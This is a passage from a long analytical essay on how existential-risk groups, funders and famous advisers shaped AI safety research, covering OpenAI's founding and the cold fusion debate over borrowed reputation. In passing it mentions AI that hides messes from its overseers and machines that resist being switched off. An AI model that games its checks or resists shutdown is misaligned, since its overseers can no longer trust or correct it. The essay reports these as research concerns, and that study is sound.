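Without the Singularity Institute, Bostrom's institute and the groups that followed them, people who study existential risk might have paid less attention to AI. They might also have described its danger differently, for example as a question of who owns the machines instead of how to give a machine the right goals. Both claims are plausible, but nobody can check what would have happened without these groups. The groups probably influenced how researchers describe the danger from AI more than how many people work on it. They mattered much less for nuclear war and climate change, and it is hard to connect their advisory boards with any of these changes.

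### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk up to 2020 into three waves, each with its own values and methods. They define the waves by ideas, but particular organisations employed the researchers or paid for the work.

| Wave | Main concern | Organisations most closely involved |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist, from about 2002 | Reaching a far better "posthuman" future without a disaster on the way | Singularity Institute, Future of Humanity Institute |
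| Longtermist, from about 2009 | Doing the most good, counting people who are not yet born | Open Philanthropy, Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and the older institutes with new money |
| Systems-based, from about 2014 | How weaknesses in society turn a shock into a global catastrophe | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |

Bostrom's 2002 paper, which began the transhumanist wave, counted survival without any chance of becoming posthuman as an existential catastrophe. Researchers in this wave usually took one possible cause of disaster, such as an asteroid or a superintelligent machine, and traced the steps from it to extinction, looking for one that someone could prevent. In practice they worked mostly on a few new technologies.

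The longtermists kept most of these researchers and brought in many more. They favoured AI safety and also gave engineered pandemics more attention than the transhumanists had. Beard and Torres think effective altruists with longtermist views may have made up "a significant majority" of the field by about 2020.

The third wave drew on disaster studies and environmental science. In 2014 Seth Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh proposed studying how much environmental damage human society could suffer and still recover. In 2018 a group at the Cambridge centre argued that a global catastrophe needs three things: the failure of a system that people depend on, a way for the damage to spread worldwide, and a failure to stop either. A regional famine, for example, threatens humanity only if its effects spread much further.

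The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly, fit neatly into one discipline and flatter people's belief in their own ingenuity. AI is one of her examples. Soil erosion and overfishing develop slowly and have many causes, so they attract less interest from people who study extinction.

Researchers in different places chose different subjects, which suggests that organisations influenced the agenda. The advisory boards seem to have had little influence. The Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute shared five advisers, including Hawking, Musk and Russell, yet the institute concentrated on AI while the centre came to host third-wave research. The staff, founders and funders probably contributed more to this difference than the advisers did.

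Beard, who co-wrote the history, was a researcher at the Cambridge centre and so part of the third wave. According to the history, the waves also overlapped, and many scholars moved between them without noticing any great change in their thinking.

### The words that survived

Campos and Schiff argue that MIRI and Bostrom's institute had a lasting effect because they wrote most of the influential early articles. Researchers still use their terms, including "alignment" and "corrigibility", even though Bostrom's institute has since closed and MIRI has made research a lower priority. The vocabulary has also reached policymakers.

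The central idea was older than either organisation. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people could not easily interfere with a machine once it was running, they had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. Wiener was famous and published the warning in *Science*, but no research community formed around it in the next 40 years. This suggests that the organisations mattered, because they gave people a reason to keep working on the problem and eventually paid them to do it. Wiener may also have been too early, because the computers of 1960 were far from capable of what he described.

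Stuart Russell may have helped to choose the word "alignment", which replaced Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI". In November 2014, when he was already an adviser at Cambridge, he called for AI that was "provably aligned with human values". The phrase sounded more like engineering than "Friendly AI" did, and MIRI soon adopted similar language. But Russell was writing as an AI researcher and did not need to be on an advisory board to do so.

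The words survived, but many of the beliefs behind them lost support. MIRI and Bostrom's institute thought alignment was extremely difficult and that AI might improve very suddenly. According to Campos and Schiff, influence began to pass in 2015 and 2016 to people who expected slower progress and thought the technical problems easier to solve, most importantly Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from experiments on today's systems. MIRI had instead worked mostly on the mathematics of ideal reasoners.

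*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others, helped bring this approach into academic computer science. It discusses a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of removing it. Two of its authors, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had received grants funded by Musk the year before.

Christiano is also one of the clearest links between the early groups and present-day AI products. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare pairs of a system's actions and say which they prefer. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to act in ways that program predicts people will prefer. Companies later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into helpful chatbots. But other researchers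 had been teaching machines from human feedback for years, so someone might well have developed it without him.

### Other ways to describe the danger

To show how superintelligence could be a political problem instead of a technical one, Pueyo imagines that engineers have already solved alignment and that every machine does what its company wants. Governments leave markets almost entirely alone, and companies that grow faster displace the others. They grow by keeping more of their earnings, which Pueyo writes as an equation. In simplified form:

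retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Competition would therefore reward companies for cutting everything they pay to people. Wages would fall towards the minimum that workers need to survive, or disappear if machines were cheaper. Even shareholders would lose out, because a company with no owners to pay would outgrow one that paid dividends. In this story, much of humanity may not survive even though nobody makes a mistake in programming a machine's goals.

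Pueyo's assumptions are extreme, and he says the uncertainty is vast, but his example still shows that the usual description was not the only one available. Another possibility was to avoid building dangerous machines at all. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed limiting research into technologies that were too dangerous, but the transhumanists looked for ways to develop them safely instead. MIRI did not make campaigning for a halt its main effort until more than two decades later.

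AI ethics gives some idea of what people might have worried about if the existential-risk groups had never existed. The field grew during the same years, largely separately, and drew on older work in computing and engineering ethics. Its main subjects have been biased algorithms, lost jobs, autonomous weapons and companies that do not explain how their systems make decisions. Campos and Schiff note that government documents on AI very commonly include large sections on ethics. So governments could have become concerned about AI without these groups, but they probably would not have worried about machines that resist being switched off.

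### How OpenAI began

Several new organisations followed in 2015 and 2016. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, and Huw Price took charge of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Both already had roles in the existential-risk groups. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had far greater consequences than either centre, but its connection to those groups is less direct.

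OpenAI announced its formation as a nonprofit research company on 11 December 2015. It aimed to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make a financial return. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", but did not mention extinction. The co-chairs were Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference in January, led the research.

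Emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit record how the two men arrived at the idea. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces one that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had decided the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

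In a longer email the following month, Altman proposed a small elite team and a five-person group, including himself and Musk, to govern the project. Musk agreed to every point, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*. Altman's proposed mission, quoted in The Tech Emails Files, was to create the first general AI "and use it for individual empowerment".

That February, before he emailed Musk, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had also recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk had praised the previous summer. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* claims that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI. The email gives this some support, although Altman's solution was very different from MIRI's. He treated the arrival of powerful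 AI as practically certain and concentrated on who would build it.

Campos and Schiff report that Amodei and Christiano attended OpenAI's founding dinner and that each later led its safety team. Both already had links to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's conference, which Musk and Sutskever both attended, may also have helped OpenAI get started. But the emails show a simpler motive for founding it, which was to compete with Google.

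Musk emphasised the same rivalry when he testified in April 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk told the jury OpenAI existed because Larry Page of Google had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Tegmark describes the same quarrel in *Life 3.0*, so Musk did not invent it for the trial. But Musk dates the argument to 2015, and he had already warned publicly about AI in August 2014. The argument may explain why he wanted a new laboratory, but it cannot be the source of his fear of AI.

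Musk's account of the nonprofit is less reliable. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as asking what the opposite of Google would be and answering, "An open-source nonprofit." But in a November 2015 email, which OpenAI has published, he wrote that the structure did not "seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. By 2026 he had a strong reason to forget this, because he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

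OpenAI's founding announcement said that Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and other backers had committed $1 billion. OpenAI received much less, although Campos and Schiff treat the full amount as donated. Fortune (2024) reports OpenAI's own figures of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Musk still gave OpenAI about four times as much as he gave the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

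OpenAI's founders soon decided that building advanced AI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise. In 2017 they discussed creating a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive with majority control. Sutskever reminded Musk of his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind "could create an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever shared the fear but thought it a bad reason to give Musk the same power. Musk left the board in 2018. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm 13 months later, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*.

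Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of stealing a charity. Altman denied this and said the change was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had never made safety a priority and had called employees who worked on it "jackasses". In May 2026 the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, and Musk said he would appeal.

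Two months later Musk told *The Economist*'s editor that founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). If he is right, the early groups had a large influence on AI through people they had alarmed, but the effect was the opposite of what they wanted. Google and DeepMind would have kept building AI anyway, so founding OpenAI probably changed the speed of the race and who was in it more than whether it happened.

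### A book, a technology or a donor?

The dates rule out the simplest versions of three other explanations for AI's rise up the agenda: Bostrom's book, progress in the technology, and Open Philanthropy's money.

| Date | Event | Money involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | Singularity Institute turns to the dangers of AI; Bostrom's institute opens | A few private donors; £1.3 million from James Martin for 2006–2012 |
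| 2012 | A neural network wins a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin | — |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | About $650 million |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out | — |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift | $10 million |
| December 2015 | OpenAI announces its founding | $1 billion pledged, about $135 million received |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major programme | $330 million by 2023 |
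| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | — |

*Superintelligence* reached important readers, including Musk and Altman. It came out too late to explain why Tallinn began funding the Singularity Institute, why Price and Rees founded the Cambridge centre, or why Hawking signed an article about AI in April 2014. The book's influence is also hard to separate from that of the organisations, because Bostrom wrote it at one of them and drew heavily on ideas from another. If the book mattered more than anything else, Bostrom's institute deserves more of the credit and the advisory boards less.

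Progress in deep learning is a stronger rival explanation. By 2014 machines were visibly improving, and Google was paying hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind, a company with few products. Without that progress, warnings about superintelligence might have remained as obscure as they were in 2005. It was enough to worry Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent deep learning. He left Google in 2023 and explained that recent systems had made him think machines could overtake people much sooner than he had expected.

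But deep learning does not explain why some people had been working on the problem since the early 2000s, when neural networks were unfashionable, or why so many newcomers used the vocabulary of alignment. Progress in AI probably created the audience, but the organisations already had an explanation of the problem when people became interested.

Open Philanthropy gave far more than Musk did, but its money came later. Its recorded giving for technical AI safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. The founders and early donors had therefore chosen AI well before the large sums arrived, and the Puerto Rico conference had helped to change the foundation's mind. But the money allowed the field to grow, and it gave the foundation a great deal of influence over which approaches survived.

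Most of the 2017 total was a single grant of $30 million to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff use this grant to explain why influence is difficult to measure. Critics say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous research. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps by fundraising a little sooner, and that the grant gave the foundation a chance to press for more work on safety. Settling the argument would require knowing what OpenAI would have done without the grant.

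### Counting papers and grants

A 2026 genealogy of AI safety research is an attempt to quantify this history. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation or the award of a grant, and assigns them to 129 people and organisations and 18 lines of research. It also counts papers by searching the preprint server arXiv for keywords.

Philosophy and broad strategy account for two-thirds of the listed events up to 2013 but only 6 per cent of those since 2024. Technical safety research has grown to about 60 per cent, and the mathematical work that MIRI favoured has nearly disappeared. Any control the early groups had over the field's agenda did not last long.

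The genealogy also finds that funding and research attention rarely coincide. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its $1 million in recorded grants. In AI governance, funding outpaced papers. The list has no separate grants before 2024 for research on testing models for dangerous abilities, and then about $97 million, nearly all of it within two years. A large donor therefore does not seem to explain every change of subject, although money can attract researchers several years later.

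The interpretability figure is particularly easy to misread because companies such as Anthropic pay for much of this research themselves, and their spending does not count as a grant. A subject can therefore look underfunded when its money comes from a different kind of funder. Governments have also become major funders since 2023, with Britain alone committing well over $150 million, so philanthropists have less control over the whole field than they had in 2017.

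| Year | AI safety papers found |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 |
| 2022 | 427 |
| 2023 | 890 |
| 2024 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 3,813 |

Each paper counts only once in these figures. The number of papers roughly doubled in the year after ChatGPT came out and has more than quadrupled since, which fits the view that better AI systems contributed most to the field's growth. But researchers have more reason to call their work "AI safety" when the subject is popular, so some of the growth may be existing kinds of work under a new name, which the search can't distinguish from new work.

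The genealogy is less useful for determining who set the original agenda. Only nine of its 323 events date from before 2014, and it omits the Singularity Institute's first five years. The number of events also depends on how thoroughly someone has searched each period, and recent years have had more attention. Its explanations of why one event followed another are interpretations that the dates alone cannot confirm.

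The whole field was still small in 2013, when Bostrom pointed out that scholars had published far more papers about dung beetles than about human extinction. His comparison doesn't measure AI's share of the work, and a search for "human extinction" probably misses many papers on nuclear winter or pandemics that never use the phrase.

### Which risks lost ground

Nanotechnology, which came first on Bostrom's 2002 list of sudden disasters, lost the most prominence. When his institute polled participants at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent each for nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord of the same institute put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in ten for AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics. He did not give nanotechnology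 a figure of its own. Although the questions differ slightly and Ord's figures are one person's estimates, the two risks were clearly no longer treated as equal.

Nanotechnology is the best available comparison for AI because it had many of the same advantages. The Foresight Institute, which was 14 years older than the Singularity Institute, had a popular book and a famous adviser. But nobody built Drexler's assemblers, while AI systems kept improving. This is strong evidence that an organisation with famous supporters cannot keep a risk near the top of the agenda for decades if nobody builds the technology. Wiener's case suggests that a good warning can also go unused when no organisation takes it up.

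Work on nuclear war, disease and climate change did not depend on the new groups. The Bulletin, Pugwash and the Nuclear Threat Initiative were already working on nuclear weapons. Public-health institutes studied pandemics, and in 1988 the United Nations had set up a panel to assess climate science. Effective altruists gave money to some of these older bodies, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Health Security, but the fields already had experts and government contacts.

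AI's larger share of existential-risk research does not mean that the world neglected the other dangers. A researcher who moved from climate change to AI at Cambridge would have had a noticeable effect on AI safety in 2014 and almost none on climate science. Biological risk fell in between. It had established institutions, but few concentrated on a pandemic that could end civilisation, and the longtermists added money and researchers for that work.

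### How to tell cause from coincidence

A good place to start would be a survey asking people in AI safety when they first took the problem seriously and whether a conversation, a book, a grant, a new AI system or something else changed their minds. Memories are unreliable and people may prefer a flattering explanation, so the answers would need checking against old emails, applications and papers. The case for the early groups' influence would be weaker if people with no connection to them had independently reached the same description of the problem.

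Comparing places could also help. If the groups caused the interest in AI risk, it should have appeared earlier in cities and universities where they held meetings or paid staff than in similar places where they did not. The comparison would still leave some doubt, because the founders chose Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco area partly for the people who were already there.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants offer a better test. Applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one were probably similar in ability and interest, so comparing how many in each group were working on AI safety five years later would suggest whether the money made a difference. The numbers would be small, and the comparison would require the institute's list of unsuccessful applicants and their scores.

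## Is a warning more credible when famous scientists stand behind it?

The Cambridge founders hoped that eminent supporters would make neglected risks respectable. A famous name may well persuade people to take a warning seriously without being a good reason to believe it. Economists have measured how much famous advisers impressed investors, and other researchers have tested how campaigning affects trust in scientists. It is harder to establish whether people are right to be persuaded by famous names. Huw Price spent ten years applying his argument about reputation to cold fusion, which provides a useful test.

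### The argument for borrowing a reputation

Price's argument has three main premises:

1. Scientists avoid subjects with a bad name, because taking one seriously can damage their own standing.
2. Some of these subjects may be catastrophic risks, and dismissing a real one would cost far more than investigating a false one.
3. When eminent people take a subject seriously, others can work on it with less danger to their careers.

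Eminent people should therefore lend their standing to neglected warnings.

Price describes a "reputation trap", in which scientists ignore new results on a subject because they regard it as discredited, and it stays discredited because they ignore the results. He cites Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, whose colleagues were slow to accept that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Marshall and Warren eventually won a Nobel Prize, but patients would presumably have had better treatment sooner if other doctors had listened.

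The second premise owes much to the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that people should tolerate more or less error depending on what is at stake. An emergency department treats many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks, because missing a real one could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price's slogan for dangerous technologies is "High stakes/low bar". As a simple rule, a warning is worth investigating if

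p × L > C

where p is the probability that the warning is right, L is the loss that an early investigation would prevent, and C is the cost of investigating. If a $10 million research programme could prevent $1 billion of damage, it is worth funding once p is above 1 per cent.

The rule fails if L has no upper limit. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, illustrate this with the puzzle of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that the calculation favours handing it over. A warning about the whole future of humanity can have the same effect. Price avoided the problem by setting a minimum probability, and suggested 5 per cent for cold fusion. But someone still has to estimate the probability, and the three premises provide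 no method for doing so.

### Ten years of cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They thought the cause was nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, happening at room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and most physicists dismissed it.

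Price returned to the subject in 2011 because he bet a physicist friend a dinner over which of two claims was more believable. Physicists in Italy had reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, and an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed to have a cold-fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. The friend chose the neutrinos because respectable scientists had measured them. Price chose Rossi because faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn relativity, whereas the reactor required only an unknown way of releasing energy that everyone agrees is there. The neutrino result turned out to come from a badly fastened optical cable, so the physicists' good reputation had been a poor guide to whether their result was right.

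When Price wrote about the case for the magazine *Aeon* in December 2015, he thought fraud and measurement error were both becoming less likely explanations for Rossi's results. Swedish and Italian physicists had tested the device twice and reported far more heat than chemical reactions could explain. Rossi had a US patent and a one-megawatt plant on trial in Florida. Price acknowledged that the evidence was not conclusive, but he expected the field to become mainstream soon.

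Several critics bet against Price at long odds. He would win if, within three years, either Rossi or a Californian company, Brillouin Energy, produced evidence that made a working device more likely than not. Three judges would settle any disagreement, and the winnings would go to research on existential risk.

| What Price expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rossi's reactor might well be genuine (2015) | Rossi's backers refused to pay an $89 million success fee. He sued them and settled in 2017. By 2019 Price saw evidence of dishonesty. |
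| Cold fusion would soon be mainstream (2015) | Price wrote in 2022 that its progress had been "more of a stroll than a gallop". |
| Brillouin very probably had what it claimed (March 2019) | The three judges, all physicists, decided in mid-2019 that neither Brillouin nor Rossi had reached 50 per cent. |

Google had meanwhile spent about $10 million on more careful experiments at several universities, and the researchers reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect. They did not rule it out, because they could not create the conditions that supporters considered most favourable. They had also developed better instruments for measuring heat and learned more about metals that absorb hydrogen.

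None of this made Price less confident. In 2022 he still expected cold fusion to become accepted science, and he thought there was at least an 80 per cent chance that devices built by the Japanese company Clean Planet produced heat that chemistry could not explain. He offered readers the company's own timeline of its progress as evidence, though he also pointed to three decades of related research. Only months earlier, a US government agency had written that the field still had no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand and no sound theory.

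He also argued that the critics deserved blame whether or not cold fusion was real, just as a reckless driver does even if nobody gets hurt. He proposed making "High stakes/low bar" a familiar maxim, teaching scientists how reputation traps work, discouraging insults such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", and encouraging people to be humble about subjects others have studied more closely.

Price argued more convincingly that cold fusion was worth investigating than that it worked. In 2004 about a third of the 18 experts who reviewed the field for the US Department of Energy found the evidence for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing, which does not fit its reputation as a joke. Google's test cost little compared with the value of a new source of clean energy. But Price's argument only supported investigating, and he repeatedly went on to conclude that there was probably a real effect.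 A person who believes that experts have rejected an idea unfairly can easily discount their doubts even when those doubts are justified.

### Can the method tell a neglected truth from a neglected error?

Famous supporters can help to separate truth from error only if they are more likely to support true warnings than false ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

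odds after the endorsement = odds before × (chance of endorsement if the warning is true ÷ chance of endorsement if it is false)

Suppose a neglected warning has a 5 per cent chance of being right, and that eminent scientists would endorse 60 per cent of true warnings and 30 per cent of false ones. Their endorsement raises the probability that the warning is right to nearly 10 per cent. If they endorse true and false warnings equally often, the probability stays at 5 per cent, however famous they are.

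These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the real ones depend partly on how an organisation recruits its advisers. If a scientist looks into a subject alone and becomes alarmed, that is some evidence of danger. Joining at a colleague's invitation is weaker evidence, because the scientist might have accepted even if the cause were mistaken. Many advisers to the Future of Life Institute were the founders' colleagues or already advised the Cambridge centre, so their names are probably weaker evidence than their eminence suggests.

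The history of science can also mislead here, because people remember Marshall and Warren for being right. Scientists also backed "N-rays", a supposed form of radiation from 1903, and "polywater", a supposed new form of water from the 1960s. The science writer Philip Ball, whom Price quotes, says that some people put cold fusion in the same category.

People learned more about cold fusion from the bets and Google's experiments than from anyone's reputation. The bets had a deadline, written terms and judges both sides accepted. Google's researchers looked for the effect directly. Neither method is easy to apply to human extinction, which nobody can reproduce in a laboratory, but people can bet on smaller predictions, such as whether AI systems will resist being switched off.

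Google's reputation also made the subject safer to work on, which supports Price's third premise. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said that his group got its "impetus" from the paper in *Nature*, and the European Union awarded two grants worth about €9.7 million in total, one of which mentioned Google's work in its description. But the paper had reported finding nothing, so its effect also shows that Google's name could attract people to a subject without any evidence that the central claim was true.

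### What a Nobel laureate was worth to investors

Higgins, Stephan and Thursby (2008), in *Conveying Quality and Value in Emerging Industries*, estimated the financial value of famous advisers by studying 90 biotechnology firms that were going public, 44 between 1989 and 1992 and 46 between 1996 and 2000. None had a biotechnology product ready to sell, so investors had little to judge them by. Eight of the earlier firms and seven of the later ones had links to a Nobel laureate. All the laureates in the earlier group sat on scientific advisory boards and none was a director or officer, so their position was much like Hawking's as an adviser at Cambridge.

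The economists controlled for differences in the firms' size, patents, drugs in clinical trials, research spending and other factors. In the earlier period, a laureate added about $30 million to a firm's value, while the median firm without one was worth $44.7 million. Controlling for citations to the advisers' papers hardly changed the result, so investors seem to have valued the prize itself. In the later period, a laureate made no statistically significant difference. The published version, *Conveying quality and value in emerging industries* (Higgins, Stephan and Thursby, 2011), puts the earlier gain at $24 million and again finds none in the later period.

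The later investors had more evidence for judging a firm. The average firm had more drugs in trials and nearly seven patents, compared with one patent for every two firms in the earlier period. The laureates' prizes were also older, at 23 years on average instead of about six, and the effect in the earlier period had been smaller for older prizes. Higgins and colleagues could not tell whether investors had better information by then or had been disappointed by the firms with laureates. They also left open whether the laureates had ever been a good guide to a firm's value.

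Some advisers did useful work as well. George Rathmann, who had run the biotechnology company Amgen, said its advisory board members interviewed early applicants for scientific jobs, and that the young scientists would not have come if they hadn't known that such a board took Amgen seriously. Higgins and colleagues cite Audretsch and Stephan's *Company-scientist locational links* (1996) for other roles, such as reviewing research and connecting firms with universities. *Intellectual capital or signal?* (2009), a study of alliances between firms, also concluded that scientists help companies in ways other than research.

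Much like a biotechnology investor in 1990, someone deciding whether to support an existential-risk organisation in 2012 had a list of prominent scientists but no results to inspect. If the comparison holds, Hawking's name added the most credibility in those early years and would add much less now that anyone can try a powerful AI system.

The comparison has limits. The result for the earlier period depends on only eight firms with laureates, and the laureates may have chosen firms that were already better in ways the economists could not measure. Some laureates also advised firms close to their own fields. Bruce Merrifield, who won his prize for a method of making peptides, advised a drug company, which is much closer to his expertise than AI was to Hawking's. Investors also have more reason to be careful than someone reading a headline, because they lose money if they trust the wrong name.

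### What campaigning does to trust

An adviser who lends credibility to a cause can also lose some of their own. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published an experiment with 1,235 Americans, who each read a short biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. Some posts only gave information, and others urged action. Readers found him about equally credible after five of the posts, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide emissions, but less credible after the one that called for more nuclear power stations. The posts made no significant difference to readers' trust in climate scientists in general.

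Taking sides in an election did much more damage to trust. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In an experiment reported in 2023, Floyd Zhang told some of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and gave the others unrelated information. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal much less, were less likely to want its articles on COVID-19, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose little, if at all.

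The two experiments suggest that scientists can call for more research on a danger without much harm to their reputations, but that they risk more by backing a divisive policy or a politician. Neither experiment was about AI, and neither tested the question directly by comparing the same warning with and without a famous name. Organisations may face a similar risk when their supporters are politically divisive. Musk was known mainly for cars and rockets when he became an adviser in 2014, and he has since taken sides in party politics.

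### Physicists and actors are not AI experts

Most of the Future of Life Institute's advisers had no expertise in AI, which looks worse in light of Price's own advice. He told people who doubted cold fusion to watch colleagues "closer to the action" and follow them unless they had good reason to think they knew better. In AI, those colleagues were AI researchers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics regarded work on alignment as "very fringe". Anyone who followed Price's advice in 2014 would therefore have sided with those academics against Hawking.

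The advisers can fairly reply that they were mostly asking for research, which takes little justification. People can see that something much more capable than they are might be dangerous without knowing how to build an AI system. AI researchers also had careers and funding to protect, which could have made them slow to see a problem. This defence is reasonable for a physicist who asks for research, but much weaker for one who gives a probability of disaster or recommends a particular law.

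Krueger's remark also counts against the idea that famous supporters made academics take the subject seriously. Hawking, Rees and others had backed it since the early 2010s, yet most academics still dismissed it for years. Interest has since grown quickly. Applications to MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, rose about 20-fold in three years, while AI itself was improving fast.

Lack of expertise is much less of a concern with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who began warning the public in 2023. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Their warnings are also better evidence than Hawking's, because people rarely say that their life's work may be dangerous unless they believe it. The same is true of the Chicago scientists who warned about the atomic bomb.

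But LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, so anyone who relies on experts still has to choose between them. Forecasting a catastrophe also requires judging how companies, governments and armies will behave, as well as knowing how neural networks learn, and Hinton and Bengio have no special authority on how institutions behave.

### Who was on the boards?

All 14 people known to have joined the Cambridge board by September 2014 were men working in Britain, the United States or Australia. The Future of Life Institute's list was nearly as narrow. The wider movement was also mostly male. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were male.

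A warning is no less likely to be true because it comes from a man in Cambridge, and there were few senior women in physics and computing to invite, but a narrow group can still overlook things. People who depend on rain-fed farming, for example, might have ranked crop failure above superintelligence. Cremer and Kemp also cite a theoretical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers does better than a more uniform group whose members are individually more accurate. That result comes from mathematics and computer simulation, so it doesn't show that a more varied advisory board would have given better advice. More variety would also have made little difference on a board that seldom gave advice.

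Hinton and Bengio fit this pattern too, since both are men at universities in Canada, a rich Western country.

### Who may speak for humanity?

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they wrote their critique. They mainly criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best future is the one with the most total happiness. They think very few people hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

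*Democratising Risk* objects that a small group with unusual values is defining disaster for everyone else. By Bostrom's definition, a billion years of peaceful and fair life on Earth without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably find this absurd. The paper's 2024 version adds that millionaires and billionaires fund much of the field and often hold advisory positions in it.

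Cremer and Kemp argue that these scholars are deliberately seeking influence and getting it. This is their response to the objection they expect, that the scholars are only academics who can explore any idea they like. The UN Secretary-General has used the term "existential risk" in a report on the UN's future, the British prime minister Boris Johnson referred to Toby Ord, and a London think tank passes researchers' advice to the government.

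Cremer and Kemp also give examples of advice that could do harm. Bostrom has discussed a world in which some future invention lets almost anyone destroy civilisation. One safeguard he describes is for everybody to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials can step in before a disaster. Cremer and Kemp fear that a government could use such ideas to justify permanent surveillance. They also cite a study of ordinary disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the disaster's severity.

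This exposes a gap in the case for borrowed reputation. Investigating cold fusion wasted some money and a few scientists' time. If a government restricts people's freedom because of a mistaken warning, C in the rule above becomes very large, and the warning should have to meet a higher standard. Famous scientists may be justified in demanding research on a danger but not in demanding emergency powers against it.

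The critique is weaker against warnings about extinction alone. Cremer and Kemp agree that many ethical views give reasons to prevent extinction, and they recommend studying its causes separately from what the future should contain. If organisations did that, eminent supporters could endorse a claim about danger without appearing to endorse a philosophy.

The two critics would go further and put the field's policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risks. Although a vote cannot establish whether a machine will resist being switched off, an assembly can decide how much risk people are willing to accept and what they would give up to reduce it. Fame in physics or computing does not give anyone a better claim to make those decisions.

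### A community that checks its own work

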